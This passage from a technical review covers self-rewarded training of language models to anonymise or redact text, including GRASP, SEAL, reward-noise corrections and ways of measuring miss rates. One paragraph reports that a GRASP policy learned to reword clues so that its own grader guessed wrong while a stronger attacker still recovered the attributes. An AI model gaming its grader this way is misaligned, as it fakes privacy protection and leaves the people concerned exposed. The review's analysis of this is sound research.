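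A stricter rule could require the model to mask every name-like word, number and unfamiliar term unless it can state why the text is harmless. The grader would then check whether each unmasked item has a good reason, and wouldn't have to recognise the item as sensitive. This could catch an unusual surname that the model has never seen, but it would also cause many more false alarms. It would still miss a surname such as "Baker" if the model confidently claimed that the word referred to the patient's job.

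## Self-rewarded training for anonymising text

Researchers have trained language models on the models' own judgements of privacy to rewrite short online comments, rather than to mask names in documents. In GRASP, the clearest example, this training made personal details considerably harder to guess, but the comments lost much of their meaning. The grader had also learned to grade from a stronger model.

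### Masking and rewriting

These researchers use "anonymisation" to mean rewriting a text, rather than redacting it, so that readers can't infer facts about its author. For example, the comment "even vending machines are built into apartment walls here" contains no name or address to mask, but it suggests that the author lives in Japan. Kim, Jeon and Shin (2025), in *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation*, show that Microsoft's Azure redaction tool leaves this comment unchanged. After five rounds, their model turns it into "things can sometimes be found in unexpected places", which hides the country but loses most of the meaning.

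In anonymisation, a miss is an attribute that an attacker can still guess. A false alarm corresponds to lost meaning, which comes in degrees and is harder to count than unnecessary masks. A hospital would usually want redaction rather than rewriting, because a rewritten letter might no longer state the patient's symptoms or treatment correctly.

### How well redactors work now

In *RedactionBench*, Brynjólfsson and colleagues tested 35 models on their 200 documents. Large general-purpose models with file-editing tools did best, with a mean R-Score of 0.71. Privacy Filter, a small redaction model from OpenAI, scored 0.58. *Meddies-PII* (2026) reports that Privacy Filter labels each word fragment using the text on both sides, then joins the labels into spans. Its categories are fixed, so it may not flag a detail that identifies someone only when combined with other details.

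Two models can have the same R-Score of 0.71 and make different errors. With 100 sensitive items, one model could miss 29 and make no needless redactions, while the other misses none and makes about 41 needless redactions. If a miss does 100 times as much harm as a needless redaction, the first model does 2,900 units of harm and the second does 41.

Human errors and disagreements on the benchmark limit what any grader can achieve. People missed about one in ten of the clearly sensitive items, so a hospital that checked its grader against a single reviewer would count that reviewer's misses as correct. When sensitivity depended on context, some people masked all of the items and others hardly any, so a grader has no single correct reward to match.

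Models can find most sensitive spans when developers have enough labelled data. *PRvL* (Garza, Kotal and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of model on synthetic text, and the best found about 98% of the sensitive spans. *Redakto* (Saha, Röhr and Bießmann, 2026) reports 92% to 96% for models trained on German emails and legal documents. Its models did worse on a clinical collection with only 1,439 labelled items, the kind of setting where training without labels would be most useful.

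Garza and colleagues also report a leakage score called SPriV, which divides the number of sensitive words left unmasked by the number of words in the output. Their best models scored 0.002. The score depends on how much of the text is sensitive, so it isn't a miss rate. If a model leaves one sensitive word unmasked in a 1,000-word letter, the score is 0.001 whether the letter had 50 sensitive words or five, but the miss rate is 2% in the first case and 20% in the second.

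### One model as anonymiser, attacker and judge

Kim and colleagues developed SEAL, which teaches a small model to rewrite text and to criticise its own rewrites. The training has four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads a synthetic comment and guesses the author's age, education, gender, income, location, marital status, occupation and place of birth.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the comment to block the correct guesses and scores how much of the original survives. It repeats this up to three times.
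3. The small model learns to guess, rewrite and score by imitating GPT-4o's records.
4. The small model then trains with DPO on pairs of rewrites, learning to prefer those that gave away less without being less useful.

After training, the small model repeatedly attacks and rewrites its own text without help from another model, so private text never has to leave the user's computer.

The team tested SEAL on 25 synthetic people kept out of its training. The main test set has 723 comments, and the hard set has 500 texts in which the clues are spread through a story rather than concentrated in a few words. On the main set, after one round, an outside attacker correctly guessed 39.1% of the attributes from SEAL's rewrites and 43.4% from GPT-4o's. GPT-4o did better on the hard set, at 56.8% compared with SEAL's 60.9%. Further rounds reduced SEAL's figures to 26.3% on the main set and 50.5% on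 the hard set.

In SEAL, GPT-4o's judgements and human labels determined which rewrites the model learned to prefer, so the method isn't self-rewarding. Kim and colleagues suggested training on the model's own feedback as a next step.

Shao, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentStealth*, took that step with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The model first learned to imitate attacks and rewrites produced by a larger model, DeepSeek-V3. It then trained with GRPO, using its own attacks to grade its rewrites. Half of the reward depended on whether the attacker guessed wrong, and the other half on how closely the rewrite resembled the original. The training code had to compare each guess with the true attribute, so the method still requires labels even though the model grades its own rewrites.

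| Training | Attributes protected | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 0.80 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 53.2% | 0.86 |
| Imitation only | 62.6% | 0.78 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 63.7% | 0.79 |

Imitation added about 10 percentage points of protection, while reinforcement learning added about one. The test set had only 200 texts, so one point is probably a few guesses. Without imitation first, reinforcement learning was unstable and the reward declined.

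### How GRASP calculates the reward

Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *GRASP*, kept SEAL's imitation stage but replaced DPO with GRPO. They froze a copy of the model after the imitation stage and used it as the grader. For each of 5,000 training prompts, the policy writes eight versions, and the frozen copy tries to guess the author's attributes from each one. The privacy score is

privacy = 0.7 × (1 − share of attributes guessed) + 0.3 × (1 − average confidence in those guesses).

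Only confident guesses count, but they count whether or not they are right, so this reward doesn't need the true attributes. If the grader makes no confident guess, the privacy score is 1. The frozen copy also rates usefulness from 0 to 1 by averaging scores for readability, preserved meaning and absence of invented content. The full reward is

reward = 0.9 × privacy + 0.1 × usefulness.

The reward is −1 if usefulness falls below 0.55 or if the rewrite is less than half or more than twice the length of the original.

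These weights strongly favour privacy. With eight attributes and the average confidence unchanged, hiding one more attribute adds 0.079 to the reward. Letting usefulness fall from 1 to the floor of 0.55 lowers the reward by only 0.045, so the policy gets a higher reward by hiding one more attribute even if usefulness drops all the way to the floor.

The floor doesn't protect meaning well either. A fluent rewrite that invents nothing but keeps none of the original meaning scores about 0.67 for usefulness, well above the floor. The length limits prevent empty output but still allow a vague sentence of the right length.

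Because rewards are normalised within each group, one penalty of −1 can shrink the differences in advantage between the other rewrites. Suppose that four rewrites in a group earn 0.6 and four earn 0.7. After normalisation, the advantages of the two sets differ by 2. If one of the better rewrites fails the floor and gets −1, the gap between the remaining 0.6 and 0.7 rewrites shrinks to about 0.18. In such groups, the policy learns mainly to avoid failing and little about privacy.

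In majority voting, the policy changes the grading standard as it learns. Freezing the grader prevents this. But the policy and the grader start as the same model, so they probably miss some of the same errors.

### Results

Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh used a stronger model, GLM-5, as the attacker in their tests. The table shows each method's most private round. The Gemini and Claude models are Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, two small commercial models from 2025.

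| Method | Main set: attributes guessed | Main set: meaning | Hard set: attributes guessed | Hard set: meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched text | 62.0% | 1.000 | 78.1% | 1.000 |
| Azure redaction | 61.0% | 0.936 | 73.4% | 0.898 |
| Gemini | 36.7% | 0.750 | 46.5% | 0.722 |
| Claude | 36.5% | 0.755 | 45.4% | 0.678 |
| SEAL | 24.4% | 0.474 | 36.9% | 0.449 |
| GRASP | 19.5% | 0.421 | 33.2% | 0.360 |

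GRASP revealed the least personal information but also preserved the least meaning. Its rewrites were still easy to read, scoring 0.98 for readability on the main set and 0.95 on the hard set. For example, it turned "rent eats up most of my paycheck these days" into "It can be expensive to find a place to live," which is fluent but no longer describes the author's situation.

The researchers also calculate an overall score, which is the relative gain in privacy minus the relative loss of usefulness. GRASP beat SEAL on both test sets under three judging models. On the hard set, Gemini's best overall score (0.301) was slightly above GRASP's (0.294). The score gives privacy and usefulness equal weight. If privacy counts at least 12% more, GRASP's most private round beats Gemini's.

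This score isn't suitable for very unequal costs, though. If privacy counts more than about 1.7 times as much as usefulness, deleting the whole text would score better than GRASP on the hard set, assuming that an empty page reveals nothing and is useless.

Even 19.5% would be high for a hospital, since the attacker still guessed about one attribute in five. The tests also treat each text separately, whereas a real attacker could combine several by the same person. GLM-5 guessed location for 5% of the main-set cases. If ten comments each independently had a 5% chance of revealing the author's location, the attacker would learn it about 40% of the time.

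### What happens when parts of the reward are removed

The researchers retrained GRASP several times, changing one part each time. Their summary shows each version at the round with its best overall score, so the rounds sometimes differ. The table below instead compares six of the eight trained versions after three rounds. It leaves out one version with fewer training prompts and one with smaller groups.

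| Version | Main set: attributes guessed | Main set: usefulness | Hard set: attributes guessed | Hard set: usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.8% | 0.905 | 56.4% | 0.917 |
| Full GRASP | 23.4% | 0.730 | 37.7% | 0.773 |
| No confidence term | 64.3% | 0.991 | 77.3% | 0.996 |
| Only correct guesses penalised | 25.2% | 0.753 | 39.5% | 0.779 |
| No usefulness floor | 21.5% | 0.650 | 31.3% | 0.677 |
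| No attacker feedback for rewriting | 23.9% | 0.693 | 35.6% | 0.717 |

Without the confidence term, the attacker guessed about as much from the rewritten text as from the original, so training had undone the protection that the model learned by imitation. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh explain that a bare count of guesses often gives every rewrite in a group the same privacy score, so GRPO can't learn from that score. Group normalisation probably makes this worse. When the privacy scores are equal, only usefulness differs, and dividing by the standard deviation turns even a small difference into a full-sized advantage. The weight of 0.1 then no longer matters, and the model can most safely keep the text useful by leaving it unchanged.

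Other results fit this explanation. The reward in AgentStealth also depended on a yes-or-no privacy result, and reinforcement learning alone raised usefulness much more than protection. In SEAL, considering confidence when choosing the preferred rewrites reduced the share of attributes guessed on the main set from 46.4% to 37.9%. A redactor could face the same problem if its grader reported only whether a letter contained a miss.

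If the reward penalises only correct guesses, the policy can also earn it by leaving a clue in place but rewording it so that its own grader guesses wrong. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh report that the policy learned to do this, and that the stronger attacker recovered the hidden attributes. For the hard set, their summary compares 43.0% guessed after two rounds under this reward with 37.7% after three rounds under the full one. The gap is smaller when the rounds match. After two rounds each, the figures were 43.0% and 43.6%, and after three they were 39.5% and 37.7%.

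The danger is real in principle, but this is weak evidence that it had much effect. Comparing how often the frozen grader and the stronger attacker guessed correctly from the same rewrites would give stronger evidence.

The usefulness floor mainly slowed the loss of meaning. On the main set, one round without the floor gave about the same result (27.2% guessed, usefulness 0.815) as two rounds with it (28.1% guessed, usefulness 0.804). The version without attacker feedback didn't see the guesses while rewriting, but its rewrites revealed less than the full version's in five of the six comparisons at equal rounds. They were also less useful each time, so the feedback may have made the model more selective without making it more private.

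### Income and place of birth

On the main set, privacy hardly improved for income and got worse for place of birth. In GRASP's most private round, GLM-5 guessed income correctly 53.6% of the time, compared with 56.1% for the untouched text. Its accuracy for place of birth rose from 32.1% to 50.0%.

The place-of-birth result probably rests on very few cases. Neither the SEAL nor the GRASP study gives the number of cases for each attribute, but the reported percentages suggest possible counts. The results for untouched text fit 28 cases for place of birth and 98 for income. GRASP's own income results, 60.7% in one round and 53.6% in another, don't fit 98 cases but match 17 and 15 out of 28. Its place-of-birth results went from 50.0% to 12.5% and back to 50.0% in successive rounds. A nearly correct guess earns half a point, so these results could come from as few as four cases.

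The researchers may therefore have scored GRASP on only part of the main set. This is an inference from rounded numbers, but another discrepancy supports it. The full version's first-round result is 31.9% in the main comparison and 37.8% in the comparison of altered versions. The hard-set results look more reliable because the two comparisons nearly agree, at 52.1% and 51.9%, and because the gender fractions for both SEAL and GRASP are consistent with 42 cases.

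On the hard set, GRASP hid place of birth much better than income. Correct guesses fell from 90.8% to 12.0% for place of birth, but only from 52.0% to 45.7% for income.

Lucky guesses may explain part of this. The attack prompt that Kim and colleagues published lets the model decline to guess any attribute except income, for which it must choose one of five bands. An attacker that always picked the most common band would sometimes be right even if the text revealed nothing. If the GRASP tests used a similar prompt, the income results overstate how much the rewrites revealed. A fair test would subtract the success rate of an attacker that never saw the text.

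### How much self-reward contributed

GRASP is good evidence that self-grading can improve a model that already knows the task. After three rounds on the hard set, the attacker guessed 56.4% of the attributes from the imitation-only model's text and 37.7% from GRASP's. The reward in the self-grading stage came entirely from the frozen copy.

Much of this gain came from rewriting more aggressively. After one round, GRASP's usefulness was 0.906, close to the imitation-only model's 0.917 after three. At that point the attacker guessed 51.9% from GRASP's rewrites, so only about 4.5 of the 18.7 percentage points came at a similar level of usefulness. The rest came with a further loss of usefulness, much as lowering a redaction threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms.

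Some of the skill also came from GPT-4o, which had taught the grader to infer attributes and judge rewrites, using synthetic comments with human labels. The AgentStealth result without imitation suggests that a small model might gain little from its own rewards unless it first learns from a better model. A hospital could still use this approach without sending out any patient data, since the larger model needs only synthetic text.

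The teaching would have to cover every attribute the hospital wants to protect. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh note that adding attributes such as health status or political views would require new examples and retraining. The grader must check each of the eight existing attributes, which may help it find clues that a general search for mistakes would overlook, but nothing directs it to look for other attributes.

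### What redaction studies have not yet tried

None of these studies bases its reward on how much harm a miss causes. GRASP's weights of 0.9 and 0.1 favour privacy, but every attribute counts equally, so revealing someone's location carries the same penalty as revealing their gender. AgentStealth gives privacy and usefulness equal weight. Neither method sets a maximum miss rate.

No published study appears to have trained a model to redact spans using rewards that it assigned itself. The closest is *MemPrivacy* (2026), which describes a model that finds private spans in text. Its developers fine-tuned the model and then trained it with GRPO on 1,000 more examples, using a reward that balances precision and recall. That reward appears to require labelled spans, and its balance is unsuitable when misses are far more harmful than false alarms. *Domain Agnostic Text Redaction from Natural Language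 Rules using Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a model that redacts text according to written rules, but it also learns from labelled answers.

*ReCoPII* (Lee, 2026) comes closest to capping misses. Lee added sentences containing personal details to existing Korean documents, and the relationships between people and details determine what a model should mask. Models trained on these documents had to stay within a fixed leakage budget. The four that did leaked at most 4.18% of what they should have masked and needlessly masked at most 5.04% of what they should have kept. With 1,000 items of each kind and each miss weighted 100 times as heavily as a false alarm, those maximum rates give a weighted total of 4,180 for misses and about 50 for false alarms. A much tighter budget would therefore be worthwhile even if it caused many more false alarms.

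A self-rewarding redactor could use GRASP's attacker but replace the usefulness judge with a count of masks. For example, the reward could subtract 100 for each identifier that the attacker recovers from the masked letter and 1 for every mask, whether needed or not. If the attacker found every exposed identifier, masking a span would raise the expected reward whenever the span's probability of being sensitive exceeded 1%, which is almost the same as the 0.99% threshold for a 100-to-1 penalty ratio. The training code would have to skip the division by the standard deviation, which could otherwise cancel the penalties.

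This design would avoid the vague rewrites that GRASP produces, because the model could only mask text, not reword it. But it would depend entirely on the attacker's ability to find what the model missed. If the grader never detects an unusual surname, masking that surname adds a penalty of 1 and prevents no other penalty, so training would teach the model to leave it in the letter.

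## Outside checks and measuring the miss rate

If a model overlooks an unusual surname both as policy and as grader, more self-grading won't help. Outside information can correct some of the rewards during training and show how many sensitive items the finished model still misses. Gupta and Joshi conclude that a small amount of outside checking recovers most of what self-generated rewards lose. The studies behind that conclusion mostly used mathematics, and some of their conditions would not hold for redaction.

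### True labels for a fifth of the problems

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), a different team from GMAE's developers, let the training code obtain true answers for only 20% of its problems. They trained three Qwen models on about 17,000 mathematics problems and averaged the scores over six tests.

| Source of reward | 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
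| Untrained model | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Majority votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| Random 20% labelled, votes for the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| CARE, 20% labelled | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| True answers for all | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Overall, random labels were no better than none, and training still collapsed. The team's method, CARE, achieved 85% to 95% of the gain from true answers. It trains two small classifiers alongside the policy. The first estimates how likely each majority vote is to be right, using signals such as how the answers split and how long they are. The training code keeps the votes that look most reliable. The second chooses which of the doubtful problems to label, and the code discards the rest.

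Discarding bad votes may matter as much as choosing good labels. When Wang and colleagues trained only on the labelled problems and ignored the votes, results improved for every selection rule they tested, including random selection. A hospital with a few labelled letters might therefore do better to train on those alone than to add thousands of unchecked votes.

To measure how useful a label would be, the team compares the advantages that the vote produces with those that the true answer would produce. In redaction, this measure can't show which wrong votes are most worth correcting, because the true answer reverses the sign of every advantage however the rollouts split. This happens, for example, when 13 of 16 rollouts wrongly leave a name in place and three mask it. If all 16 leave it in place, even a true label gives GRPO no training signal.

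CARE could also miss errors that most rollouts share. It uses its labels on votes that the first classifier rates as unreliable, then trains both classifiers further on those labels. If 15 of 16 rollouts leave a name in place, the vote looks reliable, so the name may never get a label. Using some of the labels on randomly chosen spans would give the classifiers some chance to learn about such names.

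### A proof check on the majority answer

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) replaced labels with formal proofs. The policy produces eight rollouts per problem, and software tries to prove the most common answer in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. If the proof succeeds, the rollouts with that answer earn the reward. The team tested several rules for what to do when the proof fails. The table gives averages over nine benchmarks.

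| Source of reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Proof, or the vote if there is no proof | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |
| Proof, or no reward | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Proof, or ResZero | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| True answers | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

The best version did as well as training with true answers, even though only 84.5% of the answers its check accepted were right. The errors arose mainly because software must first translate each problem into Lean and sometimes does so incorrectly. A language-model judge did worse, at 75.9%.

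The match may be less exact than it looks. Under the published formula, falling back on the vote rewards the majority answer whether or not the proof succeeds, just as ordinary majority voting does. Yet the two versions differ by 4.4 points on one model and 7.3 on another. Either the implementations differed or results vary a lot between training runs.

ResZero, the successful fallback, penalises the unproved majority answer and favours the alternatives. That makes sense in mathematics, where there are many possible answers, but redaction has only two. If 13 of 16 rollouts masked a name and no check could confirm that it was sensitive, ResZero would reward the three that leaked it.

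Redaction also has no equivalent of a proof. The nearest thing in a hospital might be to search the redacted letter for the patient's name, address and record number, which are already on file. A match proves a miss, but finding none doesn't prove that the letter is safe, because it might name a relative or use a nickname.

### How often training needs an oracle

In their arithmetic experiments, Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the faulty grader with an oracle at regular intervals. When the grader's errors caused only a plateau, using the oracle once every 10 steps largely fixed the problem. When the errors caused collapse, the oracle had to grade every second step. Less frequent use slowed the collapse only slightly.

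Even with the oracle, the policy usually kept the behaviour that triggered the false rewards. It learned to combine this behaviour with correct reasoning, so the faulty grader approved every rollout and no longer influenced training. That can't happen with a missed surname, because the policy can't both mask the surname and leave it in the letter.

In redaction, the oracle-graded and self-graded steps would keep pushing the model in opposite directions. If a wrong majority vote has reversed every reward for a span, both kinds of step push equally hard, so the oracle would have to grade more than half of the steps. The grader with a blind spot described earlier favours misses only slightly (J = −0.05), so using the oracle for one step in 20 would be just enough to outweigh it, provided the training code doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

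### Correcting rewards for known error rates

More computing power doesn't seem to make up for wrong rewards. In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, researchers trained two small Qwen models on school mathematics with deliberate reward errors. The resulting loss of accuracy persisted even when they generated many more rollouts per problem.

Another approach is to adjust the rewards using the grader's known error rates. Suppose the grader rewards a share o of wrong outputs and fails to reward a share u of right ones. A wrong output then earns o on average and a right one earns 1 − u. The corrected reward is

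(reward − o) / (1 − o − u),

which averages 0 for wrong outputs and 1 for right ones. The denominator is J.

Cai and colleagues call this a backward correction. Their forward correction reweights the training update and needs only u. They estimate u during training by having a small language model recheck answers that a rule-based grader rejected. Gupta and Joshi report that rechecking about 10% of the rejections is enough. When the grader wrongly rejected certain answer formats, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2, but with real graders the two corrections added only 1.2 to 2.8 points. The code has to apply the corrections after group normalisation, which would otherwise cancel them.

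*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) applied the backward correction to agents that operate a desktop computer by clicking and typing. A separate model judged from the final screenshot whether the agent had completed its task. To estimate that judge's error rates, Sumyk and Kosovan set aside a third of their 7,560 tasks and labelled the outcomes. On Linux, the judge accepted 25% of failures and rejected 52% of successes, for a J of about 0.23. The correction therefore turns an acceptance into a reward of about 3.3 and a rejection into −1.1.

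Across three operating systems, with a separate agent for each, the average success rate was 23.3% before training, 30.8% after training on raw rewards and 35.9% after training on corrected ones. When a single agent learned all three systems, the correction added only 1.6 points.

It isn't clear why the correction helped. With fixed error rates, the formula only shifts and stretches the rewards, so it doesn't change which outputs score higher. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that shifting and stretching the rewards makes no difference to this kind of training on average. Egashira and colleagues say the correction by Cai's team effectively changes the learning rate.

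That would explain why correction failed in the experiment mentioned earlier from *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026), which used a model's own wrong answers as labels. Before running it, Zhu and Kang removed the 16.4% of these "wrong" answers that turned out to be right. When half of the labels were wrong, the forward correction did no better overall than ordinary GRPO, even with the true error rates. The model repeated its own mistakes easily, earning 149% more reward when all the labels were wrong than when they were all right.

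Human labelling errors caused similar problems. Zhu and Kang fixed 372 of 600 examples in a collection of database queries. Even with the forward correction, models trained on the original labels were 5.1 to 16.3 points less accurate than models trained on the fixed labels.

The grader with a blind spot has an overall J of 0.67, so the correction multiplies every reward gap by about 1.5. On letters where the only possible error is a miss, its J is −0.05, so the corrected gap is −0.075 and training pushes slightly harder towards the leak than it would without the correction. Using the right error rates for those letters would fix this by reversing the grader's verdicts and multiplying them by 20. But the developer would have to know which letters they were, and would need about 330 correct letters and 330 with misses just to establish that J was below zero. The error rates may also change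 during training, as Sumyk and Kosovan warn for their agents. If a redactor learned to catch the easy names, its remaining misses would be names the grader also misses.

### Planted items

Instead of looking for real sensitive items, a developer can also insert invented names, phone numbers and record numbers at known places in the letters, run the redactor, and count how many of the invented items remain. Airport security similarly adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real luggage.

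He and colleagues distinguish rewards based on the model's own signals from rewards based on a program or the structure of the data. Planted items would provide the second kind. The training code could subtract 100 for each planted name that the policy left in place, without relying on the model to judge whether the name was sensitive. The training text would also need planted harmless passages, such as a sentence about a baker, because otherwise the policy could get the maximum reward by masking everything.

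Researchers could also use planted items to measure the conditional miss probability, at least for names like the planted ones. This is the share of the policy's misses that the grader also overlooks. Any planted names the policy missed would be real oversights, unlike errors that a researcher adds to finished work.

Two studies mentioned earlier used versions of this method. Lee inserted personal details into Korean documents, and Song planted errors for model reviewers to find. Song's reviewers caught far more of the factual errors than of the missing functions, so the measured rate depends heavily on what the researcher plants.

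This is the main weakness for redaction, because people plant the items they can think of. Suppose 900 of 1,000 naturally occurring sensitive items are ordinary names and numbers, and the model misses 0.1% of them. The other 100 are details that identify someone only in context, such as a rare job in a small town, and the model misses 20% of those. Planting only names and numbers would give an estimated miss rate of 0.1%, but the true rate is about 2.1%.

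Awkwardly placed items may also be easier to notice than natural ones, and a policy trained on them might learn to recognise the insertions themselves. A hospital knows each patient's name, so it could reduce this problem by replacing the name with a rarer one wherever it appears, leaving the surrounding text unchanged. That would test unusual surnames in natural sentences, but not contextual details that nobody had listed.

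### How many items people need to check

To measure misses on natural text, people have to check some of it. Suppose they check n sensitive items and find that the model missed none. If the true miss rate is m and the items are independent, the probability of that result is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for m gives approximately

m = 3 / n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three. With 95% confidence, the true miss rate is no higher than 3/n. Zhu and Kang used this kind of limit when they found no errors in 100 of their automatic judge's decisions and concluded that its error rate was at most 3%.

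To show that a redactor misses at most 0.1% of sensitive items, people would need to check about 3,000 sensitive items without finding a miss. If only 5% of spans are sensitive, they would have to read about 60,000 random spans. Each miss they find increases the number required.

| Misses found | Sensitive items needed for a 0.1% limit | Random spans, if 5% are sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 60,000 |
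| 1 | 4,700 | 95,000 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 126,000 |
| 3 | 7,800 | 155,000 |

A good model can easily fail the smallest version of this test. If its true miss rate is 0.05%, half the limit, the chance of finding no misses among 3,000 items is only 22%. A hospital should therefore plan for a larger sample from the start.

The rule also assumes that people find every sensitive item, but those in the RedactionBench study missed some. If reviewers overlook half of the model's misses because the same unusual names confuse both, the hospital needs 6,000 items instead of 3,000. Also, a surname that appears 20 times in one letter doesn't count as 20 independent tests.

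The Health and Human Services pilot described earlier shows why sample size matters. Its reviewers found no missed identifiers in an unstated number of pages. If those pages had contained 300 identifiers, a miss rate of 1% would still have been possible. In a run with 148,813 redactions, that rate could mean about 1,500 missed items if most of the redactions covered sensitive text.

### Correcting a self-measured miss rate

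Checking 60,000 spans by hand is slow, so a developer may want the grader to do it. Suppose the grader reports that the policy missed 0.1% of sensitive items. If it overlooks 90% of the policy's misses, it has found only one in ten of them, and the true rate is 1%. In general, if every miss it reports is real,

true miss rate = self-measured rate / (1 − conditional miss probability).

The result is very sensitive to the conditional miss probability. If it were 95% instead of 90%, the true miss rate would be 2%. If the grader overlooked 45 of 50 known misses, a developer could conclude only that this probability was likely between 78% and 97%, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 3%.

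Sampling the text the model left in place avoids this problem. Lawyers do something similar when they search large collections for documents they must give to the other side in a lawsuit. Software sorts the documents, and the lawyers read a random sample of those it discarded. They call the share of relevant documents in that sample the elusion rate.

The elusion rate can be low even when a system misses many sensitive items. Suppose a redactor processes a million spans and leaves 950,000 unmasked. Reviewers read 5,000 of those and find 20 sensitive ones, an elusion rate of 0.4%. That implies about 3,800 missed spans. If the redactor correctly masked 46,200 others, it missed 7.6% of all the sensitive spans. Sampling only unmasked text doesn't save much work, because reviewers would still need to read about 57,000 unmasked spans to demonstrate a miss rate of 0.1%.

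Prediction-powered inference combines a human-checked sample with the grader's verdicts on the whole collection. It takes the share of all unmasked spans that the grader flags as sensitive and adds the average difference between the human and grader verdicts in the sample. Suppose the grader flags 0.1% of all 950,000 unmasked spans. In the human-checked sample of 5,000, it flags five of the 20 sensitive spans and nothing else. The difference is 15 in 5,000, or 0.3%, so the corrected estimate is 0.4%.

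The correction works even with a poor grader if the sample is random and the human verdicts are right. But a poor grader doesn't save much human effort. In this example, the margin of error is about 0.15 percentage points, compared with 0.17 for the human sample alone. If the grader had found 18 of the 20 sensitive spans, the margin would have been about 0.06. The method therefore helps least when the grader misses the same things the policy misses.

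### Setting a threshold for a target miss rate

Conformal risk control uses labelled letters to choose the redaction threshold. It provides a practical way to apply the cap on misses described earlier, and it doesn't require well-calibrated probabilities. The developer calculates the share of sensitive items missed in each of n labelled letters and averages those shares. The software starts by redacting everything and raises the threshold as long as

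(n × average miss rate + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target miss rate.

The extra 1 covers the worst case, in which the model misses everything in the next letter. If the new letters resemble the labelled ones, the expected miss rate on the next letter is then no higher than the target. With 499 labelled letters and a target of 1%, the average miss rate on those letters can be at most 0.8%. A target of 0.1% requires at least 999 labelled letters, and with exactly 999 the model must catch everything in them.

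This guarantee holds only on average, so any particular letter could still leak sensitive items. A letter with one sensitive item counts as much as a letter with 50, so a hospital that cares about the total number of leaks would have to measure the loss differently. The guarantee also stops applying if the hospital starts processing letters from a new clinic with different kinds of names.

Blind spots can make the guarantee require many unnecessary redactions. In the earlier collection of 1,000 spans, the 890 lowest-rated spans contained an average of 0.2 of the 50 sensitive spans, or 0.4%. The software can't tell those 890 spans apart, so it could meet a 0.1% target only by redacting all of them. A better-calibrated model that ranked spans no better would have the same problem.

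### Sending uncertain items to people

A redactor could also send uncertain spans to a person. At a cost ratio of 100, this mainly keeps harmless text from being redacted. A reviewer who is always right eliminates the expected cost of the software's own decision. That cost is highest at the 0.99% threshold, where it is 0.99 times the cost of a false alarm, so reviewing a span is never worth more than avoiding one false alarm.

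Real reviewers save less than a perfect reviewer would. For the same 1,000 spans, the table compares a perfect reviewer with one who misses 10% of sensitive spans but never redacts harmless ones.

| Probability of being sensitive | Spans | Automatic decision | Saving per span, perfect reviewer | Saving per span, reviewer who overlooks 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 50 | Redact | 0.06 | −9.34 |
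| 10% | 20 | Redact | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| 2% | 40 | Redact | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| About 0.02% | 890 | Leave | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The imperfect reviewer does more harm than good on spans rated above about 9%, because unmasking one sensitive span is as bad as 100 needless masks. The software should redact those spans automatically and send only the 2% group to the reviewer. In a letter with 200 spans, the reviewer would check about eight. At ten seconds per span, 1,000 such letters would take about 22 hours.

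Escalation doesn't catch confident misses, because only spans with uncertain ratings go to reviewers. Suppose five of the 890 lowest-rated spans are unusual surnames. Missing them adds 500 to the total loss, far more than reviewing the 2% group removes. Better calibration training might raise some of their ratings, but only if it includes labelled names of that kind.

A hospital could therefore have its reviewers spend part of their time checking a random sample of the spans that the model labels safe. If five in every 890 of those spans were missed surnames, a sample of 500 from a large collection would have a 94% chance of including at least one. The hospital could then plant similar names in other letters to measure how often the model misses them, and use those letters as labelled examples in the next round of training.
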